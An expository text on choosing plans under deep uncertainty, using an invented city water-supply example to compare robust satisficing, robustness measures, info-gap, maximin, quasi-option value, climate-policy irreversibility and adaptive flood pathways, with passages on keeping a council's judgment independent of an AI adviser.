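Robust satisficing means choosing the plan that is good enough in the most futures. The rule therefore maximizes something, but Mogensen and Thorstad don't see this as an objection, since even a simple tally of pros and cons maximizes a total. To get around Slote's difficulty, they suggest that the council can choose among equally robust plans on other grounds, and can start by dropping any plan that is worse than another in every respect.

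### Measuring how robust a plan is

The simpler version of the rule counts futures:

robustness = futures in which the plan meets the standard ÷ all futures in the ensemble

With a standard of 50, the mixed plan passes in the wet, as-now and dry futures, so its robustness is 75%. The tuned plan passes only in the wet and as-now futures, and the large works pass only in the two dry ones, so each has a robustness of 50%. The council would choose the mixed plan.

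The other version uses the set of all probability assignments that the evidence allows, which Mogensen and Thorstad call R. For each plan, they write S for the part of R on which the plan's expected value is satisfactory, and μ(S) for how much of R that part takes up. The rule picks the plan with the largest μ(S).

Suppose, for example, that the council accepts any blend of the two hydrologists' probabilities, from no weight on the second hydrologist to full weight. As that weight increases, the tuned plan's expected value falls steadily from 70 to 48, the mixed plan's falls from 63.5 to 59.5, and that of the large works rises from 47 to 60.5. If the standard is an expected value of at least 55, the mixed plan meets it on every blend, the tuned plan on 68% of them, and the large works on 41%.

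### The case for the rule

Broome would have the council settle on one blend and maximize expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad assume that the evidence allows many blends, and they borrow other philosophers' idea of treating each blend as a member of a committee. The committee then needs a rule for making decisions, and the table shows what several such rules recommend for the city.

| Rule | What it recommends | Result with the two hydrologists |
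|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Any plan with the highest expected value on at least one blend | All three plans are acceptable |
| Conservative | Only a plan with the highest expected value on every blend | No plan is acceptable |
| MaxMinEU | The plan whose lowest expected value is highest | Mixed plan (59.5, against 48 and 47) |
| HurwiczEU | The plan with the highest weighted average of its lowest and highest expected values | Mixed plan, unless the highest value gets more than about 64% of the weight |
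| Starr's domain criterion | The plan that has the highest expected value on the most blends | Mixed plan (58% of blends) |
| Robust satisficing | The plan that meets the standard (here 55) on the most blends | Mixed plan (100% of blends) |

The argument's next premise is that one or two committee members shouldn't decide alone whether a plan is acceptable. Under the Liberal rule, a single member can make a plan acceptable even if everyone else thinks it is a poor choice. The Maximal rule, which excludes a plan only if some other plan beats it on every blend, is at least as permissive. The Conservative rule is too strict, because it lets any member veto any plan.

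MaxMinEU scores each plan using only the estimate of the member most pessimistic about it, and HurwiczEU also uses the estimate of the most optimistic member. Both give a sensible answer for the city, but Mogensen and Thorstad describe a case where HurwiczEU seems to go wrong. In that case, two tax policies do about equally well if markets work as textbooks describe and about equally badly if market failures are severe, but one does much better if the failures are moderate. HurwiczEU rates the two about the same, and may even rank the worse policy higher because of a tiny advantage at the extremes.

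This premise rests on intuition, and a cautious council could reject it. If the pessimist on the committee expects the city to run out of water, the council may think the pessimist's view deserves more weight than the others. But anyone who accepts the premise has a reason to want robustness, meaning support from a large part of the committee.

Robustness alone doesn't lead to satisficing, however. In the early 1960s Martin Starr proposed what is now called the domain criterion, which weights every probability assignment equally and selects the plan that is best on the most assignments. On the hydrologists' blends, that is the mixed plan, which is best on 58%, compared with 36% for the tuned plan and 6% for the large works. RDM researchers cite Starr as an inspiration, but his rule still requires finding the best plan on each assignment.

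Mogensen and Thorstad explain the preference for satisficing by comparing the two rules to voting systems. Starr's criterion works like an ordinary election in which each member votes for one favourite, so it is vulnerable to vote-splitting. Suppose engineers add a second version of the mixed plan, with a slightly larger recycling plant, that scores 55, 68, 66 and 47 in the four futures. The original then gets 31% of the votes and the new version 29%, so the tuned plan wins with 36%, although more than 60% of the committee prefer either version of the mixed plan to the tuned plan.

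Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which each member votes for every acceptable option. With a standard of 55, both versions of the mixed plan get every vote and the tuned plan gets 68%, so adding the new version takes no votes from the old one. This matters for policies because people can divide any policy into any number of versions, and an AI system could produce fifty versions of the mixed plan in a few minutes.

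The protection works only if the standard is set before the plans are compared and doesn't depend on the other plans. RDM studies more often define "good enough" as low regret, which depends on how the other plans score. Suppose a plan passes in a future if its regret there is at most 35. The mixed plan passes in all four futures and the tuned plan in three. Now add a flood-storage plan that scores 95 in the wet future and very little in the others. The mixed plan's regret in the wet future rises from 5 to 40, so it fails there and ties with the tuned plan at three passes. The flood-storage plan removes the mixed plan's lead even though nobody would choose it. An AI system that draws up the list of alternatives can therefore change the result without changing any plan's score.

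Lempert and colleagues defended using regret in 2003 because decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish later compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think that protection against vote-splitting matters much more. They add that an outcome can be catastrophic even if nobody could have avoided it. If every plan leaves the city without water in some future, they all have zero regret there, so a council that looked only at regret would find no fault with any of them in that future.

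According to Mogensen and Thorstad, the strongest obstacle to justifying the rule is that approval voting may be better than picking favourites but still worse than some other system that needs no standard for "good enough". In the city's case, the original committee could hold head-to-head votes without agreeing on what counts as good enough. The mixed plan would beat the tuned plan by 64% to 36% and the large works by 94% to 6%.

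### Does counting bring the probabilities back?

Someone has to decide how much each blend counts before anyone can say that a plan passes on 68% of them. Equal weights look very much like a probability distribution over probability distributions, and Savage pointed out that anyone who has such a distribution can average it. If every blend of the two hydrologists' views is equally likely, the average probabilities are 0.15 for the wet future, 0.4 for as-now, 0.25 for dry and 0.2 for very dry. The council then has a single set of probabilities, and Broome would ask why it doesn't maximize expected value.

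Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial reply. A measure is a probability measure only if it covers a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Philosophers such as James Joyce hold that incomplete evidence calls for an equally imprecise opinion, represented by the whole set of assignments. On this view, no single assignment in the set is the correct one. A council that measures the size of S is therefore measuring how widely a plan is supported, much as someone can count votes without believing that one voter must be right about everything.

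They doubt that this will satisfy everyone. DMDU researchers often write that the probabilities are unknown, which suggests that one set of probabilities is correct but nobody can tell which. Counting probability assignments may also appeal to people because they implicitly treat the assignments as equally likely.

The reply fails altogether when analysts count futures, the more common practice in RDM. Exactly one future will happen, so equal weights on futures behave like equal probabilities, and Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to evade here. The count also depends on how finely the analysts divide the futures. At a standard of 70, the large works pass in two of the four futures, and the other plans pass in one, the as-now future. If the analysts split that future into three, with slightly different birth rates but the same scores, the tuned and mixed plans pass in three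 of the six futures and the large works in two.

The objection is right about futures, but the council can check how much it affects the result. *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, a set of course notes, says of average regret that analysts often assume equal weights but don't have to. At a standard of 50, the mixed plan passes in every future where the tuned plan does, and also in the dry future, so it is at least as robust as the tuned plan whatever the weights. It also beats the large works unless the very dry future is more likely than the wet and as-now futures combined, which neither hydrologist believes. At a standard of 70, the comparison between the large works and the tuned plan depends on whether the two dry futures together are more likely than the as-now future, and the hydrologists disagree about that.

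### No long-run record

A council might not care about the philosophy if the rule had a good record. Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that people would have to test whether RDM leads to better decisions than traditional methods. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that nobody can yet do this for long-term policy, because the methods are recent and the results of the decisions are decades away. Existing studies cover how decision-makers use the tools and what they think of them.

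There is plenty of evidence that traditional forecasting fails under deep uncertainty, but it doesn't favour robust satisficing over any other alternative, including ones nobody has invented yet. Someone could also argue that robust satisficing suits what psychologists know about how people decide. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that evidence on how any decision procedure performs over long periods is very poor, and that if it were better, the uncertainty wouldn't be so deep. They conclude that the case for robust satisficing has to rest mainly on intuitions about good choices, though they leave room for indirect evidence. Anyone who recommends maximizing expected value for a fifty-year plan on the grounds that it works faces the same lack of evidence.

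### How much the standard matters

The worked example used a standard of 50. The table below shows in how many of the four futures each plan passes at other standards.

| Standard | Tuned plan | Mixed plan | Large works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | **4** | 3 |
| 50 | 2 | **3** | 2 |
| 60 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 70 | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| 90 | **1** | 0 | 0 |

Every plan ranks first under some standard for "good enough". The mixed plan alone ranks first when the standard is any whole number from 21 to 55, the large works alone from 66 to 75, and the tuned plan alone above 80.

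The last row shows that a demanding standard is not necessarily a cautious one. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, associate a very high threshold with strong aversion to risk, but here it selects the plan that scores 0 in the very dry future. This happens because a pass-or-fail count ignores how badly a plan fails. With a standard of 90, the mixed plan's 45 in that future and the tuned plan's 0 both count simply as failures.

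### How much the measure matters

Even with a fixed set of plans and futures, analysts can measure robustness in many ways, and several studies have found that the choice of measure changes which plan ranks first. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) found that water supply plans for the Research Triangle region of North Carolina differed substantially depending on how analysts generated plans, sampled futures, measured robustness and identified the important uncertainties. It also found that some common definitions of robustness had undesirable effects on the ranking of plans.

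*Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change* (Reed and Herman, 2016) gives more detail on the same case. Each utility had to decide when to restrict demand, when to transfer water from its neighbours, how much revenue to save for droughts and how much to spend on insurance. The utilities wanted reliability above 99%, restrictions in fewer than 20% of years and worst-case costs below 5%. Of the robustness measures the researchers compared, only a satisficing measure that applied several standards at once led to a plan that met these requirements.

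This result is partly circular, since a measure that rewards meeting the utilities' standards should favor a plan that meets them. But it also means the other measures led to plans the utilities had already described as inadequate. Reed and Herman also found that growth in demand affected success more than the water cycle did, so a test that varied only the climate could have missed the main weakness.

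At Lake Como in Italy, operators have to keep the lake low to prevent floods in the city of Como and high to supply farms and hydropower plants downstream. McPhail and colleagues summarise a 2016 study by Giuliani and Castelletti that compared five classic decision rules there, from the most pessimistic to the most optimistic. The study found that analysts who choose a rule that doesn't match the decision-maker's attitude can underestimate how well the system will perform.

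McPhail and colleagues then made a broader comparison, using 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply in 125 futures, 19 ways of operating Lake Como in 28 futures, and 11 flood plans for the Waas, an imaginary river based on part of the Rhine delta, in 3,000 futures. For each pair of measures, they calculated how often the two ranked a pair of plans in the same order. Two unrelated rankings without ties would agree about half the time.

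| Measures compared | Adelaide: supply | Como: flooding | Como: irrigation | Waas: damage | Waas: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average result and largest regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Average result and worst result | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Best result and worst result | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Largest regret and shortfall below the plan's own median | 63% | 97% | 6% | 87% | 89% |

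The first row is reassuring because average results and largest regrets led to nearly the same rankings everywhere. For the Waas, most of the measures agreed, so a planner there could worry less about which one to use. Measures tend to agree when one plan does better than another in most futures.

The figures for Adelaide are low because many plans had a reliability of 0% in their worst future, so ranking by the worst result left them tied. The 6% for irrigation at Lake Como is more striking, because ranking the plans by two reasonable-sounding measures put them in almost opposite orders. McPhail and colleagues attribute the disagreement to climate change reducing the snow that fills the lake, which affects the operating policies unevenly across futures.

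None of the ten measures in the comparison's rankings counts the futures in which a plan meets a threshold, and this gap matters for robust satisficing. McPhail and colleagues describe that measure and call it "Starr's domain criterion", although Starr's own rule counted the probability assignments on which a plan is best. Not every study finds large differences. McPhail and colleagues report that Lempert and Collins got similar results in 2007 from maximizing expected utility, taking precautions and using an RDM measure based on regret.

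### Info-gap theory and maximin

Yakov Ben-Haim developed another version of robust satisficing, called info-gap decision theory. It starts from a best estimate of the future and measures how wrong that estimate can be before the plan fails:

α̂ = max { α : (lowest result for any future in U(α)) ≥ standard }

U(α) is the set of all futures within a distance α of the estimate. The analyst enlarges this set until it contains a future in which the plan misses the standard. The plan's robustness, α̂, is the largest distance at which the plan still meets the standard in every future in the set.

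For the hundred futures in the stress test, suppose the best estimate is no change in rainfall or demand, and each step away from it means 3 percentage points of rainfall loss and 5 points of demand growth. The tuned plan passes in every future up to six steps away, which covers any combination of rainfall loss up to 18% and demand growth up to 30%. It fails at seven steps, for example when rainfall drops by 21% and demand grows by 25%, so its robustness is 6.

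Now suppose the best estimate is a 12% loss of rainfall and 20% growth in demand. The plan still fails in the same futures as before, but its robustness falls to 2. Under deep uncertainty, the council has little reason to trust either estimate, so it can't tell which robustness figure to use. McPhail and colleagues left info-gap out of their comparison because, they argue, it tests robustness only near an expected future and so doesn't suit deep uncertainty. They also object to its assumption that uncertainty grows at the same rate for every factor. In the example, someone had to decide that 3 points of rainfall are equivalent to 5 points of demand.

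Ben-Haim replies that planners often can't put any limit on how bad the future might be, so they can't examine the whole range. His theory measures how much forecast error a plan can tolerate and still give an acceptable result. This is useful to a council that has to start from some estimate, because if the tuned plan failed one step from the forecast, the council could reject it without further work. But success near the forecast is much weaker evidence for a plan, because actual conditions in the 2070s may be very different from the forecast.

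The formula for info-gap also resembles maximin, a much older rule that the statistician Abraham Wald set out in 1950. Maximin picks the plan with the best worst result. In the council's table of four futures, the worst results are 0 for the tuned plan, 45 for the mixed plan and 20 for the large works, so maximin picks the mixed plan. *Why is it so difficult for DMDU scholars …* (Sniedovich, 2022) criticises how the field handles both ideas. Sniedovich has long argued that info-gap is a form of maximin applied only near an estimate. Ben-Haim disagrees, because info-gap does not involve finding the worst outcome overall.

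Maximin needs no probabilities, no estimate and no standard, which makes it attractive to a council that can't agree on any of them. Its weakness is that it judges each plan only by its worst result. If the analysts had included a future so dry that every plan scored 0, the three plans would have tied, as many of the plans in Adelaide did. Maximin would also reject a plan that does very well in 9,999 futures and badly in one, in favour of a plan whose worst result is slightly less bad. Robust satisficing avoids that problem, but the council has to set a standard.

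### Who should set the standard

The council should set the standard, because choosing one means deciding how much hardship the city will accept. Engineers, with help from an AI system, can explain what a given level of reliability would mean for hospitals, farms and households, but neither the engineers nor the system has the authority to decide that 30 days of water restrictions a year are tolerable and 40 are not.

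The council can set a separate limit for each thing it cares about, as the North Carolina utilities did, instead of relying on a single score out of 100. A future then counts as a pass only if the plan meets every limit. Farmers and householders can argue for their own limits without first agreeing on how to weigh their interests against each other. Some goals have no natural limit, though. McPhail and colleagues recommend pass-or-fail measures for firm requirements, such as meeting demand for water or staying within a fixed budget, and suggest measuring regret where the concern is overspending on works that turn out to be unnecessary.

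As in the stress test, the council should agree on these limits before it sees the AI system's proposal. Each of the three plans wins at some standard, so a council member who has seen the scores can choose a plan by choosing a standard. A member who wants the tuned plan could propose 90, one who wants the large works could propose 70, and both would seem to be arguing from principle. An AI system that suggests a standard along with its plan raises the same problem, even if nobody intended it, because the standard may suit the plan.

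If the council decides early, it may pick a standard that every plan meets, or one that no plan can meet in any future, and it will then have to change it. It should make the change in public, give its reasons, and have every plan scored again. It should also ask for the results at nearby standards. A council that chose 50 would learn that the mixed plan keeps its lead if the standard falls to 21, but loses it if the standard rises to 56.

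## When is a reversible plan worth its cost?

Expected value and robust satisficing, as applied so far, score each plan as though the council will choose once and leave the plan alone for fifty years. But the council will know more about the climate in ten years than it does today, and it can use that knowledge if the plan still allows changes. Keeping a plan open to change usually costs something, so the council needs a way to tell when doing so is worth the cost.

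### A plan with a second decision in it

Suppose the city's engineers add a staged plan to the list. The city builds a small treatment plant now, on a site with room for a much bigger one, and in year ten the council either stops there or expands. These scores are invented, like those of the other plans:

| Staged plan | Wet | As now | Dry | Very dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in year ten | 58 | 80 | 35 | 5 |
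| Expand in year ten | 25 | 45 | 65 | 65 |

Using the first hydrologist's probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1), the expected value is 59.1 for stopping and 47 for expanding. An analyst who works only with averages would value the staged plan at 59.1, the higher of the two, and so rank it below the mixed plan (63.5) and the tuned plan (70).

But the council doesn't have to choose between stopping and expanding today. If it knows for certain by year ten whether the climate is turning dry, it will stop in the wet and as-now futures and expand in the other two:

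0.2 × 58 + 0.5 × 80 + 0.2 × 65 + 0.1 × 65 = 71.1

The staged plan now ranks first, just ahead of the tuned plan. The 12 points between 59.1 and 71.1 are its quasi-option value, what the council gains by deciding after it has learned something. Arrow and Fisher named this kind of value in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

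The standard model has two periods. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets it out for a piece of wild land that someone can preserve or develop. Development is permanent, so developing in the first period settles the second period too. Preserving the land leaves both choices open. Write B(0, θ) for the second-period benefit of preserving the land and B(1, θ) for the benefit of developing it, where θ stands for whatever is uncertain today. Then, with E for the average over all futures:

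quasi-option value = E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

The first term is the average value of making the better choice in each future. The second is the value of the single choice that is better on average. The first can't be smaller, because someone who chooses separately in each future is free to choose the same thing every time. In the staged plan, the first term is 71.1 and the second is 59.1. The result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher says that replacing uncertain benefits with their averages may seem irrational, but that he and generations of other cost-benefit analysts have done it.

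According to the OECD, the value of waiting matters to a decision only when the outcome is uncertain, the choice is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more before making it. If a city could sell a desalination plant for what it paid, it could build the plant now and undo a mistake later, so it would gain little by waiting. If nobody learned anything during a ten-year wait, the city would face the same choice at the end of it.

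Finance theorists call the same quantity the value of an option to postpone an investment, while environmental economists call it the value of information. Fisher showed that the two formulas are equivalent. The right to expand in year ten has extra value only if the city learns something first, and better rainfall data has no value for this decision once the city has signed a contract for the large works.

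### How good the signal has to be

No council will get a perfect signal. Suppose the signal is right with probability q in every future, and the council acts on it. If the council always made the wrong choice, the staged plan would score 25, 45, 35 and 5, for an expected value of 35. So:

expected value = 71.1 × q + 35 × (1 − q) = 35 + 36.1q

The staged plan beats the mixed plan if the signal is right more than about 79% of the time, and it beats the tuned plan only above about 97%. Below about 67%, the council would do better to ignore the signal and stop.

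Rainfall records alone may not be good enough for deciding whether to expand. Suppose annual rainfall has a standard deviation of 20% of its average, and the average in a dry climate is 10% lower than today's. The council expands if the average for the first ten years is more than 5% below today's. If the years are independent and normally distributed, the council will correctly tell a dry climate from an unchanged one about 79% of the time, which is just enough for the staged plan to match the mixed plan. To reach 97%, it would need about 56 years of rainfall records, longer than the plan lasts. Droughts that persist from year to year would make the records even less informative, though evidence from climate models could help.

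The answer also depends on whose probabilities the council uses:

| Probabilities | Best of the original plans | Staged plan, no signal | Staged plan, perfect signal | Accuracy needed to beat the best original plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hydrologist | Tuned plan, 70 | 59.1 | 71.1 | 97% |
| Halfway between | Mixed plan, 61.5 | 51 | 70 | 78% |
| Second hydrologist | Large works, 60.5 | 55 | 68.8 | 80% |

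The quasi-option value is largest in the middle row, at about 19 points. Stopping and expanding have almost the same expected value there, so information is most useful. A council that already trusts the forecast that the climate will not change has much less reason to choose a plan that lets it decide again later.

Robust satisficing leads to a similar conclusion. If the council makes the right choice in year ten, the staged plan scores at least 58 in every future, and its largest regret is 20, compared with 35 for the mixed plan. If the council makes the wrong choice, the staged plan falls short of the standard of 50 in all four futures. The staged plan is therefore robust only if the signal works.

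The comparison is also a little unfair to the other plans, because the city could change them too. For example, it could add a small desalination plant to the tuned plan in year ten if the reservoirs were falling. The council should ask the AI system to score every plan with the later changes the city could realistically make. Otherwise, the comparison will credit only the staged plan for flexibility.

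### The prospect of learning can justify spending more now

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) showed that expecting to learn more later isn't always a reason to commit to less today. It compared decision-makers who face the same uncertainty but expect different amounts of information before their second decision.

In some cases, the prospect of better information is a reason to keep options open. If the first choice is all or nothing, that prospect never makes the irreversible option more attractive. A planner who is permanently converting farmland into highways should pave less at first if more information is coming.

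Expecting to learn more can be a reason to keep fewer options open. Someone who will soon know more about investment returns has a reason to save more now, because money spent is gone. But better information will also let that person use savings more effectively and worry less about the future, which is a reason to spend more now. In Epstein's model, the prospect of more information increases saving if a measure of risk aversion is below 1, reduces it if the measure is above 1, and has no effect at exactly 1. A council might likewise put less into its drought fund if it expects a reliable forecast in ten years.

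Epstein's other exception is a firm that orders machinery now and hires workers later, after learning more about the price of its product. A firm that expects to learn more should order fewer machines if workers can easily replace them. Otherwise it may do better to order more, because extra workers would be of little use without machines if the price turned out to be high. The city has a similar choice about the pipes for its small treatment plant. Pipes wide enough for the bigger plant cost more, and the city can't get the money back, but without them the council might find in year ten that it can no longer afford to expand.

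*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* replies that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had recognised, but finds that the effect fails when people are unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. The council therefore can't decide how much to build just from knowing that more information is coming. It also has to ask what it would do with that information and which investments it would need to have made already.

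### Counting what a first step leaves open

Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta's measure from 1972, mentioned earlier as a rule with hidden probabilities, needs neither scores nor a signal:

robustness of a first step = acceptable end states still reachable after it ÷ all acceptable end states

They called this robustness, but it measures how many choices remain, not how well a plan performs across the ensemble. Suppose engineers consider four end states acceptable for the city: the present reservoir with a recycling plant, the present reservoir with a desalination plant, a larger reservoir alone, and a larger reservoir with a recycling plant.

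| First step | End states still open | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buy land for future works and repair leaks | All of them | 100% |
| Enlarge the reservoir | Larger reservoir, alone or with recycling | 50% |
| Build the recycling plant | Recycling, with either reservoir | 50% |
| Build the desalination plant | Desalination with the present reservoir | 25% |

Counting the end states that a first step leaves open is easy to explain in a public meeting, and it can show that the step rules out more than people had noticed. But it ignores cost, so an end state counts as open even if reaching it later would cost three times as much. It also ignores that the city may be much more likely to need some end states than others.

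Doing nothing also appears to score 100%, but its score falls to 50% if developers build houses in the valley that the larger reservoir would flood, because two of the four end states disappear while the council waits. Analysts who use the measure should therefore account for what other people will do and how the climate will change in the meantime.

### When waiting is hard to undo

Climate policy has the same problem on a much larger scale. A government that delays can still cut emissions next year, but much of the carbon dioxide released in the meantime will stay in the atmosphere for centuries, which is a reason to emit less today. But a government that acts early may spend money on equipment that turns out to be unnecessary, and that risk is a reason to invest less in pollution control. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied the tension between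 these two concerns.

Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains why long-lasting pollution is a reason to act early, while the need for long-lived equipment is a reason to wait. If pollution turns out to be less harmful than expected, a government can relax its limits, but if it turns out to be worse, nobody can quickly remove what has built up. However, if the government has already invested in long-lived equipment and the pollution turns out to be less harmful, it has paid for protection it didn't need. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both effects.

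Kolstad, and Ulph and Ulph in 1997, also studied when irreversibility should change what people do today. According to Pindyck, it should if it would constrain them in some plausible future. In the simplest case, the irreversibility of emissions should affect today's decisions only if a later government might want to remove more carbon from the air than it emits.

Several early models favoured waiting. Pindyck reports that when Kolstad added learning to a standard climate-economy model, only the irreversibility of the equipment affected the best policy. Temperatures changed slowly enough for later governments to make up for a delay by cutting emissions slightly more.

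Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calculated how large the reward for waiting could be. In his basic model, a government can make one permanent cut in emissions to zero, while the social cost of pollution drifts unpredictably. Without uncertainty, it should act when the value of the damage avoided equals the cost of the cut. With uncertainty, the damage has to be higher than that by a factor of γ ÷ (γ − 1), where γ is the positive solution of:

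½σ²γ(γ − 1) + αγ − r = 0

Here r is the discount rate, α is the expected growth rate of the social cost of a unit of pollution, and σ is its volatility. With a discount rate of 4%, no expected growth and volatility of 20% a year, γ is 2, so the damage has to reach twice the usual threshold before the government should act. With volatility of 10%, it has to reach about 1.4 times the usual threshold.

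That is a strong case for delay, but it relies on comparing a permanent commitment with a short wait. A carbon tax need not be permanent, because a later government can change it. Pindyck cites work by Kolstad in which temporary cuts did better than permanent ones. Pindyck's 2006 review adds that the models supporting delay left out catastrophes. Models that include them can support earlier and stricter cuts, if the chance of a catastrophe rises strongly with the concentration of greenhouse gases. He found no clear answer overall.

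According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while early action is better if learning is slow and tipping points may be near. The paper also cites Pindyck in support of the view that climate irreversibility usually matters more, but that view seems inconsistent with his review and his own models.

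More recent studies that test policies across many futures mostly favour early action. Lamontagne and colleagues (2019) looked at how delay affects the chance of an acceptable outcome. As Tutella (2019), in *Study finds global action needed to ensure acceptable climate futures*, reports, they examined 5.2 million possible futures and called a future tolerable if it met all of these limits:

- warming of no more than 2°C at the end of the century;
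- emission cuts that cost less than 3% of world output;
- climate damage below 2% of world output.

Truthdig's *New Study Calls for ‘Immediate Action’ on Climate Crisis* reports that the futures varied in 24 uncertain factors and that relatively few were tolerable. For at least a 50% chance of a tolerable future, the world would have to reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2030, according to Future Hindsight's *Achieving Tolerable Climate* (2019). Even fast cuts succeeded only if the climate was not very sensitive to carbon dioxide. Tufts Now's *Few pathways to an acceptable climate future without immediate action* (2019) explains that if the climate is more sensitive, fewer tolerable futures remain, and in some scenarios it may already be too late. Lamontagne and colleagues wrote that failing to increase cuts rapidly "all but guarantees failure" over a very wide range of sensitivities.

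The 50% is a share of the futures tested, not a forecast. The 2030 date depends on the limits used to define "tolerable", although Tutella reports that the conclusions held under many other definitions. The result still shows why a government that waits loses some of its options. With 2030 only a few years away, most of the paths that met that date are probably no longer available.

In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of mistake. They built 100 versions of a climate-economy model, found the best emissions path for each, and tested every path in all 100 versions. The path with the smallest maximum regret reached full decarbonisation in 2050. A path that maximized expected welfare, treating all versions as equally likely, did so nearly thirty years later.

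The difference arises because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused, on average, about four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. The largest regret was about fifteen times as high. The path with the lowest average regret also reached full decarbonisation in 2050, so that date doesn't depend on looking only at the worst case. But the highest regrets came mostly from versions in which climate damage permanently slows economic growth, and economists disagree about whether it does. Someone who thinks such damage is very unlikely has less reason to accept the result.

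Governments can also adjust their climate policy as they learn. *Adaptive mitigation strategies hedge against extreme climate futures* (Marangoni, 2021) found that strategies that respond to observed temperatures greatly reduce high regrets. They limit overspending if the climate proves less sensitive than expected, and excessive warming if it proves more sensitive. A government can therefore start cutting emissions early and still revise the pace later.

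### Legal, physical and political reversibility

When an AI system describes a plan as reversible, the council should ask what kind of reversibility it means. A policy is legally reversible if somebody has the authority to end it. It is physically reversible if people can also undo its effects, which they can't do if it has driven a species extinct. It is politically reversible if those in power at the time would be willing to end it.

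A British tax cut shows that a policy can be easy to reverse legally but hard to reverse politically. In March 2022 the government cut fuel duty by 5p a litre for twelve months. The law allowed the old rate to return after that, and restoring it needed no construction work. But drivers would have noticed the increase at once, so Conservative and then Labour chancellors extended the cut, and it was still in force at the end of 2025.

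Even when a government reverses a policy, it may not recover what it lost. Britain ended its failed probation contracts early, but that couldn't undo the crimes committed in the meantime.

Political reversibility affects the value of the staged plan directly. Suppose the council gets a perfect signal in year ten, but an expansion means higher water bills, so it expands only a fraction p of the times it should. On the first hydrologist's probabilities:

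expected value = 59.1 + 12p

The council gets the full 12 points of quasi-option value only if it always follows through. If it does so half the time, the staged plan is worth 65.1, a little more than the mixed plan. For the staged plan to beat the tuned plan, the council would have to follow through about 91% of the time, even with a perfect signal.

The present council can improve those odds. It can buy the land for the larger plant, set aside money for the expansion and require a public vote in year ten. It can also agree on a signpost, such as average rainfall, and the trigger value at which the plan must change. These steps don't fully bind a future council, but they make inaction harder to overlook.

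### What an AI adviser adds

AI systems could make staged plans more valuable. If a system can redo a year-long analysis in a week, the council can review its plan more often. Better use of climate and groundwater data could also make the signal more accurate. Using the first hydrologist's probabilities, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds about 0.36 points to the staged plan's value, so going from 79% to 90% would add about 4 points. Faster analysis won't speed up construction, though, and the council still has to wait for the evidence.

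Revising a recommendation too often is also risky. Under the earlier rainfall assumptions, a single year's rainfall identifies a dry climate only about 60% of the time, below the 67% needed to make the signal worth following. If a system changed its recommendation every year on such evidence, the city could start an expansion after one dry winter and regret it after two wet ones. The council can review the evidence every year, but should commit to building only when the evidence is strong enough to justify the cost.

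The council may also become dependent on its adviser. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that AI systems can give people the appearance of a meaningful choice while weakening their ability to form, question and revise their aims. Systems do this partly by ranking options and deciding how they appear. Ji's argument is philosophical, and its main examples concern individuals, such as a student who chooses a computer science degree just as AI changes the job market. It doesn't measure how much capacity a government loses by relying on AI advice.

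Still, it is easy to imagine this happening in a water department. If its engineers stop maintaining their own model of the aquifer, the system that proposed the staged plan may be the only adviser able to analyse an expansion by year ten. The council would still have the legal right to stop or expand, but it would struggle to judge the advice or notice a missing option. The system's developer might also have withdrawn it by then, or changed it so much that nobody could reproduce the original analysis.

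The city can reduce this risk by keeping the simulator, the data and the reasons for the first decision in a form another team can use. Its engineers should rerun the stop-or-expand analysis every few years without the original system. The council should include the cost of that work when it compares the staged plan with the others.

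## How do adaptive plans work in flood defence?

British and Dutch flood planners already use plans that leave the largest decisions for later, with sea level as the main signal for when to make them. The best-known method is Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP), which Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues described in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). Planners who use it form a long-term vision, commit to short-term actions and set up a framework to guide later ones. The Thames Estuary plan and the Dutch Delta Programme work in much the same way. Both have run for more than ten years, which is long enough to check whether officials adjusted them when the evidence changed, but not whether they will protect London and Rotterdam from flooding in 2100.

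### Drawing a pathways map

Suppose the city in the example also lies on an estuary, and the council has set a standard for how often the sea may flood it. The engineers first work out how much sea-level rise each measure can take before the city no longer meets that standard. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, call this an adaptation tipping point. It is a condition, such as 70 cm of rise, rather than a date, so people who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can still agree on it. The engineers then note which measures can follow which. These figures are invented:

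| Measure | Works up to a rise of | What can follow it | Years from trigger to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present walls | 30 cm | Higher walls or storm barrier | Already there |
| Higher walls | 70 cm | Storm barrier or dam | 10 |
| Storm barrier, open except in storms | 150 cm | Dam | 25 |
| Dam with locks and pumps | 300 cm | Nothing on this map | 30 |

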